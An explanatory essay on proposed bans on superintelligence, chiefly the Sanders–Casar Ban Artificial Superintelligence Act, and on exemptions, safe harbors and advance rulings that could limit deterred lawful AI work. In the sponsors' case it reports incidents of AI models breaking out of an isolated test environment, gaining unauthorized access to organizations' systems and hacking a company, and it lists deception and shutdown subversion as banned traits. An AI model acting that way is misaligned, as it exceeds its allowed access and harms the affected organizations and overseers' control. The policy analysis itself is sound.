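# Safe harbors, exemptions and advance rulings in a ban on superintelligence

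## Proposed bans on superintelligence and the lawful work they could deter

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that exceeds human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks. Since 2025, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed laws and treaties that would forbid anyone to build it. Such a law must distinguish the systems it forbids from the AI that hospitals, universities and software firms already use, and people working near that boundary will not always know whether their work is lawful. Some will drop a lawful project rather than find out in court. In securities, export-control and drug law, legislators and regulators have developed exemptions, numeric thresholds, safe harbors, no-action letters and advance rulings to reduce the same uncertainty. How well these would work for superintelligence depends first on what the proposed bans forbid.

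### From a public appeal to draft law

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the machine learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson.

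A government could use both conditions, scientific agreement and public buy-in, to decide roughly when to repeal the ban, but a laboratory could not use them to decide whether its current project counts as superintelligence. The demand also leaves open who would certify that scientists agree, and what poll or vote would show buy-in. That is reasonable in a public appeal, but whoever turns it into law has to settle those points.

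The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, drafted a treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A private member's bill in the United Kingdom, brought forward by an individual legislator rather than the government, defines the AI it covers differently. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it would curb AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the responsible human authorities. This definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is. The bill would also restrict precursors to such AI and create new criminal offences, though private member's bills very rarely become law.

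### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and released the bill on 23 September. Between those dates, the sponsors narrowed their public description of what they meant to ban.

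*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from the day of the announcement, defines superintelligence as a system with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that could easily be modified to have such abilities. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The 23 September release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

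The difference is large for anyone who builds general-purpose AI, because a system that only matched people across a wide range of tasks would have counted as superintelligence under the earlier wording but not under the later one. The September release also omits the phrase about easy modification, which could have covered a modest model because of how a stranger might modify it. The later wording is still hard to apply because, like the earlier one, it doesn't specify which humans set the standard (the average adult or the best specialist in each field, for example) or how to count domains. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have beaten people at certain specialized tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough areas becomes unlawful.

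The bill does not rely on that definition alone. It also bans systems with any one of several listed capabilities, which the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The purpose is to stop development before the forbidden thing exists, since a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the bill's general test, which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and counts six listed examples. He describes two:

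- the capacity to automate AI research and development, or to "greatly accelerate" it
- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers

Roll Call, in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), gives three more:

- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, that is, to help people who could not otherwise manage it
- the capacity to deceive humans
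- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions

The bill prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any one of the six, and deployment includes use inside a company. The ban on development covers laboratories. The ban on possession could cover a university department that has downloaded a model someone else trained, and the ban on funding could cover an investor or charitable foundation that employs no programmers.

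Besides the permanent ban, the bill would temporarily pause the most advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Press accounts describe a licensing process for advanced AI after that. Roll Call reports that firms would submit plans to the department before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a government authorization to develop or distribute models that meet certain technical requirements. For superintelligence, the sponsors' summary provides only for destruction under the agency's supervision. Dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, would be removed under supervision. The summary lists no exempt systems or users, though exemptions usually appear in a bill's definitions and seldom in a one-page summary.

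The Statement's prohibition is conditional, then, and the Act's is not. Only the pause has an end built into it.

Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company and cancels its charter. According to Tom's Guide, the government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, and could order a dangerous system taken offline, altered or disabled.

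Criminal liability also extends to people who break the law recklessly, and this may matter more to an ordinary developer than the length of the sentence. In American criminal law a person is reckless, broadly, if he knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. A developer who recognises a real chance that his model could deceive people and carries on could therefore be prosecuted, even if he did not intend to build a system with a forbidden trait and was not sure that he had. This is awkward for careful firms, because an engineer who tests a model for dangerous capabilities and records an ambiguous result creates evidence that he knew of the risk, which would not exist if he had never run the test.

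### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar argue mainly from what AI companies have admitted. Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. His office pointed to statements by the large developers that they would halt if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to honour them. It also cited the incidents of summer 2026. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, and that a Meta model hacked another company after an error in a test set-up gave it internet access.

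In the announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, Casar called cutting-edge AI less regulated than the average food truck. In a radio interview, WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he described superintelligence as an "AI superweapon" and cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban and about 25% opposed one. He answered the objection that China would carry on by saying that Chinese models currently train on American ones, so American rules and export controls together would slow both countries while diplomats worked on a treaty. The bill's supporters include an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, who spoke for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*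 (2026).

The underlying disagreement is about whether it is worse to stop harmless work or to let dangerous work through. Sanders concedes that the experts' fears may turn out to be misplaced, but he thinks legislators should act on them anyway because the possible harm is a catastrophe for humanity. People who accept this argument will tolerate a ban that stops a good deal of harmless work and will see every exemption as a possible loophole, while those who doubt it will see the loss of harmless work as the ban's main drawback.

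### Does the ban already cover existing systems?

Schlangen's central objection in Reason is that, on the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories are developing now. The sponsors' September press material states that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and can get past restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as traits and forbids any system that displays even one. Schlangen also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but, as Schlangen points out, the word "automate" has no such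 qualifier.

The argument is strong, but it depends on one reading of "automate", and the quoted words allow others. If a system must be able to automate the whole process of AI research, perhaps no current system qualifies. If automating any part of it is enough, then so does a short program that tries a few hundred training settings overnight and keeps the best one, and researchers have used such programs for many years. A department or a court would choose the reading later, and its choice could make the phrase cover almost nothing or almost everything. The press-release sentence does not settle which reading is right, since the sponsors wrote it to persuade the public and courts give such material limited weight.

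The sponsors may not regard coverage of today's frontier models as a mistake. Casar said in the same release that the bill would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities, including the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of humans. For the few companies at the frontier, Schlangen's objection is therefore partly a disagreement about what conduct the ban should stop, which a better-drafted exemption would not resolve. Opinions differ on how the bill would affect ordinary products. Tom's Guide expects that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Casar told reporters on a press call that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs", but his assurance does not bind a prosecutor.

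Defenders of the industry also cite medical work in opposing a ban. ITIF (2026), a statement from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, responded to the 3 September announcement before the sponsors had released the text. In it, the foundation's president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. His objection would apply equally to a clearly worded ban on more capable AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, takes a position in between. Roll Call reports that he gave the sponsors credit for taking superintelligence seriously but wants a "more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

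### A shorter bill, and January 2027

In early November 2026 the Act was still in committee. The Los Angeles Times had said from the start that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than restrict it. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends. Sanders intends to reintroduce his when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, according to TechRadar.

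Reason reports that Casar has also called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He thought such a bill might even attract Republican votes. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed back to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. By Schlangen's reading, however, the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, so it is not much help in drafting the narrower bill.

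The missing definition could determine which laboratories the ban covers. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains the term as AI building more advanced versions of itself "without human input". A statute that included those last three words would not cover a laboratory where engineers supervise AI-written research code, but one that omitted them might. Representative Ro Khanna of California has announced a separate bill that keeps the qualification. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, it would at least temporarily ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input, and would punish developers who disable safeguards or "knowingly" deploy an unauthorized system. A developer who honestly misjudged his model would face much less risk under a "knowingly"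 standard than under a "recklessly" standard.

### The chilling effect, and the devices against it

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people abandon or change lawful work because they fear that someone might treat it as unlawful. The term doesn't cover losses that a ban causes on purpose, such as the Act stopping a frontier laboratory from training a model that designs its own successor.

A ban on superintelligence could deter lawful work even when a conviction is unlikely. A safety researcher might train a small model to lie so that she can test methods for catching lies, which gives the model the capacity to deceive humans. A security company might sell a tool that breaks into its clients' computers, with their consent, to find the holes before criminals do. A hospital spin-off might use AI to search for drug molecules, and a board member might ask whether a program that predicts which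 compounds are poisonous could "uplift" a chemical weapon. Probably none of these people is building anything that could lead to superintelligence, and a sensible court might well agree. But the spin-off's founder is weighing the profit on one product against the end of his company and a possible prison term, so he might drop the project even if he thinks a conviction is unlikely. Nobody outside the company will hear about it, which makes the loss hard to measure, although economists have tried.

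Safe harbors, exemptions and advance rulings can all limit how much lawful work a ban deters, and a simpler example makes them easier to tell apart. Suppose a town passes a by-law against "dangerous fires", with prison for anyone who lights one. Few people object to the aim, but half the residents stop using their barbecues in case those count as dangerous.

A council that bans fires could write a listed exemption, which excludes named kinds of things, such as barbecues and candles. It could also set a threshold, so that the ban does not apply to any fire less than a metre across, whatever its purpose. For AI, the usual candidate for the threshold is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A research exemption depends on who is doing the work and why. For example, it could allow the fire brigade to burn down a derelict house of any size to train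 its recruits.

A safe harbor is a set of steps that protects anyone who follows them from liability. Under a safe harbor for bonfires, a householder who keeps his fire ten metres from any building, has a hose to hand and puts the fire out by midnight is not liable, even if a neighbour could have convinced a court that the fire was dangerous. He must still be able to prove that he took those steps.

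Other devices involve asking first. Suppose a woman describes her planned midsummer bonfire in a letter to the fire marshal. In a no-action letter, the marshal's staff reply that they will not recommend prosecution if she does what she described. The letter does not make the fire lawful, and her neighbour may still sue. An advance ruling goes further, because the council itself decides, before she lights the fire, whether it is a "dangerous fire" under the by-law. If nobody may light a fire until the council has answered, the ruling becomes pre-clearance. The Sanders–Casar bill would require this kind of approval for advanced AI.

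Suppose a man lights forty fires in a tight ring, each ninety centimetres across. An anti-evasion clause lets the town treat them as one fire.

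## How uncertainty deters lawful work, and what each device changes

A company that cares only about the average outcome will go ahead with a lawful project under an unclear ban when the project's value to it (B) is greater than the probability that a court will find a violation (p) times the loss that would follow (L). *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang 2016) applies this rule to firms that can only act or abstain and that face a fixed penalty.

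If the law were perfectly clear and courts never made mistakes, p would be zero for every lawful project. It is above zero because an agency may get the facts wrong, or a judge may read a phrase like "could lead to" superintelligence more broadly than the company's lawyers did.

### An invented example: the drug-discovery company

An imaginary company, which later sections return to, wants to train a model that predicts which molecules would make useful drugs. Training would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model would be worth $20 million to the company. A conviction would destroy the company, at a cost of $1.5 billion.

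The model cannot lead to superintelligence, but it learns which compounds are poisonous, and a prosecutor might call that help with chemical weapons. The company breaks even if the chance of a conviction is about 1 in 75, which is the project's $20 million gain divided by the $1.5 billion loss from a conviction. If the lawyers estimate the chance at 2%, the expected loss is $30 million and the company drops the project. If they estimate it at 0.2%, the expected loss is $3 million and the company proceeds, although the model is equally harmless in both cases.

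In most fields, a client would be very pleased to hear that a lawyer is 98% sure a plan is lawful. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov 2017) describes how American tax lawyers grade their opinions from "will" (very likely to succeed) down to "reasonable basis", and how deals worth billions depend on the grade. The Securities and Exchange Commission expects companies that issue securities to have at least a "more likely than not" opinion behind an uncertain tax position. The drug company, by contrast, needs near certainty because it stands to lose 75 times what it could gain.

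The company could also ask the regulator first. Suppose an advance ruling costs $4 million in fees and delay, and a favourable answer leaves p at 0.1%, since a court might still find that the company had departed from the plan it described. The remaining expected loss is $1.5 million, which brings the total to $5.5 million, and the project is once again worth doing. A company that already thought its risk was 0.2% wouldn't ask, because it expects to lose only $3 million without a ruling. If the project were worth only $5 million, the company would drop it at p = 2% whether or not rulings were available.

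The regulator might also say no, in which case the company has spent $4 million for nothing. With these numbers, asking is worth the money if the chance of a favourable answer is above about 22%, though companies have other reasons to avoid asking. Asking could also cost more than $4 million, because a model may be out of date after a year's wait for an answer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of the legal challenges that American AI rules might face, warns of a mismatch between bureaucratic timelines and AI progress.

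It is hard to establish how often companies drop lawful AI projects because the rules are uncertain. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which examines why organisations abandon AI systems, lists unclear regulatory guidance among the factors that may slow development. It also lists "regulatory flight", where a firm avoids developing a technology in a strictly regulated region. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), on the European Union's AI Act, cites studies and surveys that link uncertainty about the rules to hesitant investment. Surveys are weak evidence of how much work is lost, because firms have reason to sound discouraged while legislators are still negotiating the rules.

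### When uncertainty deters too much, and when too little

Developers also choose how far to go, for example how large a model to train or how much of their research to hand over to it. The best-known economic treatment of that choice is Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). An earlier version for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), sets out the mathematics with the example of a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields.

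Let x be the level of fire risk the railway chooses. The railway gains B(x) from running more trains or spending less on spark arresters. The neighbours expect to lose L(x), which the railway must pay as damages if a court finds against it. The best level overall, x*, is the point past which a little more risk adds more to the neighbours' expected losses than to the railway's gains. If the railway knew that the legal limit was x*, it would take exactly that much risk.

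Suppose it knows only F(x), the chance that the court will set the limit below the risk it took. It now expects to end up with B(x) − F(x)L(x). Starting from x*, its gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

where the dash marks the rate at which a quantity rises as x rises. The first part is the additional harm to the neighbours, multiplied by the chance that the railway will not have to pay for it, and it tempts the railway to go too far. The second part is the whole bill for damages, multiplied by the additional chance of having to pay it, and it holds the railway back. If the second part is larger, the railway takes more care than is worth taking, which economists call over-deterrence. If the first is larger, the law under-deters.

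Which part wins depends a good deal on how vague the law is. Craswell and Calfee ran simulations in which the best level was 500, a higher number meant less care, and the court's limit varied evenly around 500. Raskolnikov reproduces one of them and adds the chance that a court would find the chosen conduct lawful:

| Spread of possible limits (standard deviation) | Level people choose (best level: 500) | Chance a court finds it lawful |
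|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | 100% |
| 100 | 407 | 82% |
| 400 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 626 | 45% |

With a spread of 100, a little more care greatly improves the odds in court, so people stay far below 500. With a spread of 1,000, the limit could be almost anywhere and extra care barely improves the odds, so people take less care. At 400, the two errors happen to cancel.

Part of a superintelligence ban could plausibly be so vague that taking more care would do little to reduce a developer's legal risk. For example, ordinary chatbots arguably have some capacity to deceive humans, which is one of the traits in the Sanders–Casar bill. A developer who thinks a court might convict the maker of any chatbot gains little legal protection by making his own more honest.

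The penalty for a slight violation matters too. Calfee and Craswell show that if violators pay only for the harm they cause beyond the legal limit, uncertainty can under-deter but never over-deter, because someone just over the line owes almost nothing. Dissolving a company is close to the opposite rule, because a firm loses everything whether it is barely or far over the line. Their ideal fixed penalty is the additional harm from going slightly past x*, divided by the additional chance of liability. A penalty the sponsors chose with the builders of superintelligence in mind is probably many times too large for someone near the edge of a vague precursor trait.

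Calfee and Craswell also show that risk aversion makes the excess caution worse. At p = 1% the drug company's expected loss is $15 million, so shareholders with money in many companies would want it to proceed, but a founder who has all his savings in the company and could go to prison may well refuse.

L can also be too small to deter. A shell company with $5 million in the bank and a project that might be worth $1 billion would go ahead even with a 50% chance of conviction, because it can lose only the $5 million. This is one argument for prison terms, which punish the people behind a company even when it has few assets.

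Raskolnikov objects that the framework of over- and under-deterrence assumes we know the best level of behaviour, and for many laws nobody does. That is true of AI, where supporters and opponents of a ban disagree about what that level is. He looks instead at the chance that a court would find people's conduct lawful, and finds that it generally rises as the law becomes clearer, as it does in the table, from 45% to 100%. The pattern broke down in nine of his forty simulated cases, but only at levels of uncertainty he considers unrealistic, and he concedes that simulations are not a proof. If he is right, supporters of the ban also have reason to want clear wording, since vague wording would leave more people in breach of it. Raskolnikov adds that clients press their lawyers to accept less and less effort as enough to satisfy a vague rule, so compliance tends to decline unless the government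 steps in.

### The case for leaving some doubt

Lang thinks some doubt can be useful. European competition law exempts some exclusive-dealing agreements when the firms' market shares are below 30%, but firms can't predict what share the European Commission will measure. A firm with 25% of the market and little to gain may therefore abandon a lawful agreement, while a firm with 35% and a great deal to gain takes the chance. Officials can't see how much each firm stands to gain, but the doubt deters those with little to gain. Lang proves that a small amount of doubt improves matters overall if the authority has set the limit well.

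This argument applies poorly to superintelligence. In one version of Lang's model, the largest amount of doubt certain to help equals the penalty minus the cost of imposing it, all divided by twice the rate at which harm rises past the line. That amount grows with the penalty but shrinks as the rise in harm gets steeper, and a ban on superintelligence presumes a very steep rise. The firms that carry on despite the doubt would also be those with the most to gain, possibly the frontier laboratories.

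Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, offer another defence of vague standards. People guess what a standard like "reasonable care" requires partly from their own situation, so someone who finds it easy to take care assumes that the law requires a lot of it. This works well in the paper's model, where the same lapse does the same harm whoever commits it. Under a superintelligence ban, however, the laboratory with the most to lose by holding back would tend to read the ban most leniently, and its projects may be the most dangerous.

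Lang doesn't recommend writing deliberately ambiguous laws. He suggests that specific exceptions such as safe harbors can steer deterrence towards harmful conduct.

### What the devices change in the company's sum

Most of the devices work by lowering p. If the ban applied only above a compute threshold, and that threshold were higher than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the drug company could count its operations before it started and be nearly certain that the ban didn't cover its work. A listed exemption for drug-discovery software would help almost as much, but a prosecutor could argue that it doesn't cover a model that also answers general chemistry questions. Under a research exemption, the $20 million the company hopes to make would count against its claim to be exempt.

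A safe harbor lowers p, but the company must pay for the steps it requires. If those steps cost $2 million and left p at 0.1%, the company's total expected cost would be $3.5 million, which is less than with the ruling, and it would not have to wait for an official. A no-action letter lowers only the part of p that comes from the agency whose staff wrote it. If that agency accounted for three quarters of the original 2%, the remaining 0.5% would still leave the company with an expected cost of $7.5 million.

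An anti-evasion clause raises p again, including for honest firms. If the clause raised the exempt company's risk from 0.1% to 1.5%, the expected loss would be $22.5 million and the company would again drop the project.

A legislature could lower L instead. With a maximum loss of $100 million, a 2% risk would give the drug company an expected loss of only $2 million. But a laboratory with a forbidden project worth several billion would accept a $100 million loss and proceed, so the legislature would have to keep a heavier penalty for serious violations.

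Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. The drug company would rather have a narrow exemption that plainly covers it than a broad one that leaves p at 2%. They find an exception for people who act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans. Such a regulator tends to approve only plans that seem to clear the standard by a wide margin, and uncertainty about the standard gives more plans a chance of appearing to do so. Some applicants under a pre-clearance system may therefore have little reason to lobby for clearer rules.

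### The regulator's sum

The official who decides whether to exempt the drug company makes a different calculation. Let q be the chance that an exempted project is really a dangerous one that the ban would have stopped, and H the harm it would do. The exemption is worthwhile only if q times H is less than B. If B is $20 million and q is 1 in 100,000, the official should refuse the exemption if H is more than $2 trillion ($20 million times 100,000).

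The official should count the project's value to everyone, including patients. If patients and others gain nine times as much as the company does, the total is $200 million and the limit on H rises to $20 trillion. But an exemption adds value only if the company would otherwise have dropped the project. If its lawyers already put p at 0.2%, the company will go ahead anyway, and society gains very little from the exemption in return for whatever risk it adds.

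If H is the death of everyone on Earth, counting each of eight billion lives as $10 million makes H $80,000 trillion. The exemption is then worth granting only if q is below 1 in 4 billion, and no inspector could show that q is that low for a chemistry model or anything else. People who also count the generations who would never be born get an even lower threshold. Supporters of a ban who expect extinction therefore want very narrow exemptions, and their reasoning is right if one accepts their H and a q that is not vanishingly small. They also distrust low estimates of q from developers, whose leaders, according to Sanders, are losing control of the technology.

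Their worry grows with the number of exempted projects. If the state exempts ten thousand independent projects, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 9.5%. The benefits multiply as well, so the break-even harm hardly changes, but many people who would accept a risk of 1 in 100,000 would not accept a risk of nearly 1 in 10.

Narrowing an exemption can reduce q, and so can checking each project. Suppose a ruling costs $4 million and the examination behind it catches nine dangerous projects in ten. Then q falls to 1 in a million, the project is worth $16 million after the cost of the ruling, and the limit on H rises from $2 trillion to $16 trillion. That limit is still too low for anyone who puts H at $80,000 trillion.

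Critics can dispute q by questioning how a program that ranks molecules would come to threaten humanity. They can also point out that q counts only dangers the ban would have stopped, which excludes groups that would build superintelligence in secret or abroad with or without an exemption for drug research. They can dispute H by arguing that a system more capable than people might still be controllable, or that engineers would notice trouble in time to shut it down. And if any tiny chance of extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit, the calculation would rule out much existing software as well as the drug model, because nobody can prove that software's risk is below 1 in 4 billion either.

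Others, such as Daniel Castro, reject the ban itself. They think its greatest harm is the loss of the advanced AI it is meant to prevent, which an exemption for a drug-discovery model would not restore.

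## Exemptions for narrow and specialized systems

An exemption for narrow systems is safe only if its wording keeps anyone from passing off a dangerous system as a narrow one. Drafters can name a field of use (such as drug discovery), describe something exempt systems cannot do (such as work outside one stated purpose), or write a closed list of exempt products and leave everything else under the ban.

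Three products show how these wordings differ. The drug company's model ranks molecules and takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A hospital's imaging classifier labels each chest X-ray as normal or suspicious. A software firm's coding assistant, built on a general language model, writes code, runs it and fixes whatever fails. Hardly anyone wants a ban to cover the classifier. The coding assistant is much closer to what Sanders and Casar fear, because a system that can write and test software can also help to write and test AI.

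### Exempting a field of use

Suppose a ban exempted "systems developed for medical or pharmaceutical use". The main attraction of this wording is that drug companies and hospitals would know they were exempt before they spent any money. Software firms would not be exempt unless the drafter added software development to the exempted fields, and then a laboratory automating its own AI research could claim the exemption too.

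Exempting systems by field is risky because the field identifies a system's customers but reveals little about the system itself. A laboratory could train a very capable general model and truthfully say that it was for medicine. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay that argues for closing off superintelligence while developing more limited AI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre observes that people pursuing superintelligence often cite curing all diseases as a reason. An unconditional exemption for medical AI might therefore cover the projects that the ban is meant to stop.

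MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, adds such a condition. Its Article VIII permits and encourages application-specific research, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks, provided that the research "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The preceding paragraph is more lenient and leaves application-specific research unrestricted if it does not advance those capabilities "toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] levels". Suppose the drug company discovers a slightly better way to train models on long sequences, which would also help language models a little. This would advance general capabilities, but nowhere near to superintelligence, so the work seems to satisfy one paragraph and fail the other, and a cautious lawyer would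 plan for the stricter one.

The research exemption would not be enough for the company anyway, because the treaty also prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations (see the next section on numeric thresholds), and the company's run is three times that size. The company would need a separate carve-out under Article IV, which lets the treaty's technical body authorize and oversee larger runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. The United States and China could each veto a carve-out. Until the technical body granted one, the treaty would forbid the project even though another of its articles encourages it.

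The hospital's classifier would probably be far too small to reach any of the treaty's training limits. The coding assistant appears in none of the lists. Both articles end with a general phrase ("other specialized applications" in Article VIII), but it may not cover the assistant, because a tool that improves at programming is plausibly improving at reasoning too.

The MIRI drafters also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and that a refined version should clearly exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept the definition broad because a treaty against machine learning alone might encourage researchers to reach superintelligence by some other method. Excluding the classifier from the definition would protect the hospital better than an exemption would, at least in a criminal court, because a prosecutor normally has to prove that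 a system meets the definition, whereas a defendant often has to produce evidence that an exemption applies.

### Exempting systems for what they cannot do

A drafter who doesn't trust developers' descriptions of their own purposes can look at the system instead. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), a bill known as the GUARD Act or S. 3062, does this for chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, mainly to keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a friendship or an emotional relationship. The bill's definition of a chatbot covers any software that takes open-ended input in ordinary language and gives adaptive replies that nobody has fully written in advance. It then excludes a service that meets two conditions:

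- its responses are "limited to contextualized replies"
- it is "unable to respond on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose"

The bill does not define "contextualized replies", and the phrase does little to distinguish one service from another, since the definition of a chatbot already requires output that responds to context. The exemption therefore depends mainly on the second condition, particularly the word "unable".

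An airline that wants a booking assistant will usually take a general language model, tune it on booking questions and instruct it to decline everything else. A determined passenger may still be able to get it to write a poem or a history essay, because the underlying model still has those abilities. MIRI's drafters note that it is relatively easy to craft inputs that get past the restrictions on today's leading models. If "unable" means that no input could produce an answer on another topic, almost no general model tuned for one job qualifies. If it means that the service refuses other topics in normal use, the airline's assistant qualifies, and so might a very capable system whose owner has told it to discuss only flights.

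The Judiciary Committee rewrote much of the bill before reporting it in May 2026, but it left the exclusion unchanged and narrowed the bill in other ways. The original bill required every chatbot provider to make users open accounts and prove their age. The amended bill requires this only of AI companion providers, and it defines companions more narrowly. The exclusion still matters for the bill's new offences, such as making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it induces minors to commit suicide, but the meaning of "unable" is now much less important to a firm with a booking assistant. Narrowing a duty can sometimes protect harmless products more reliably than refining the exemption.

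Under a superintelligence ban with the same wording, the imaging classifier would be exempt on any reading, because it can only label images. The drug model would be exempt if it accepted only molecular structures. If chemists could also type questions to it in English, its exemption would depend on who "specified" its purpose and how narrowly. The coding assistant would not be exempt, because the model inside it can discuss anything.

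### General models tuned for one job

Aguirre expects that under a cap on training compute, developers would spend perhaps half the budget on a general model and the other half tuning it to a very high level in a narrower range of tasks. He points out that a system needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive a car reliably enough to be safe, even though driving is nominally a narrow task. An exemption limited to systems with no general ability would therefore push developers away from designs that might be safer in use.

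The task a developer trained a system on also doesn't show whether the system is narrow. Some people call language models narrow AI because they learn by predicting text. Aguirre calls this misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the resulting model is surprisingly general.

The amount of computation used to train a system hints at whether it is narrow. He says that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. He puts GPT-4's figure at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which makes AlphaFold's roughly 2 × 10²⁰. The imaginary drug company's model would take 15,000 times as much as AlphaFold, so an inspector could reasonably suspect that it contained a general model, and the company would have to show otherwise.

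The most defensible rule for a superintelligence ban is probably that a tuned model has the same legal status as the model it is built on. If the general model is lawful, tuning it to read X-rays rarely makes it more likely to lead to superintelligence, and the hospital that does the tuning should not need an exemption. If the general model is unlawful, an exemption for the tuned version would let anyone keep a forbidden system by calling it an X-ray reader. Filters and instructions should have little effect on a model's status where the user holds a copy of it. Aguirre advises assuming that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model. The hospital would still depend on its supplier's compliance, though. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, it could possess a banned system because its supplier had misjudged a precursor trait, and it has no practical way to check.

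### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The website for his essay, *Keep The Future Human*, says nobody should build systems with high levels of all three "until we can guarantee they are secure". A system that lacks one of them is easier to control, and a system that lacks two is easier still.

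He defines each property so that regulators could test for it. Autonomy is strong if the system can perform many-step tasks or take consequential actions in the world without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for and has a significant ability to learn new ones. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general model. The requirements get stricter as the number of strong properties rises. Most of the requirements involve a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

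| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, with a kill switch nobody can remove |
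| Above 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

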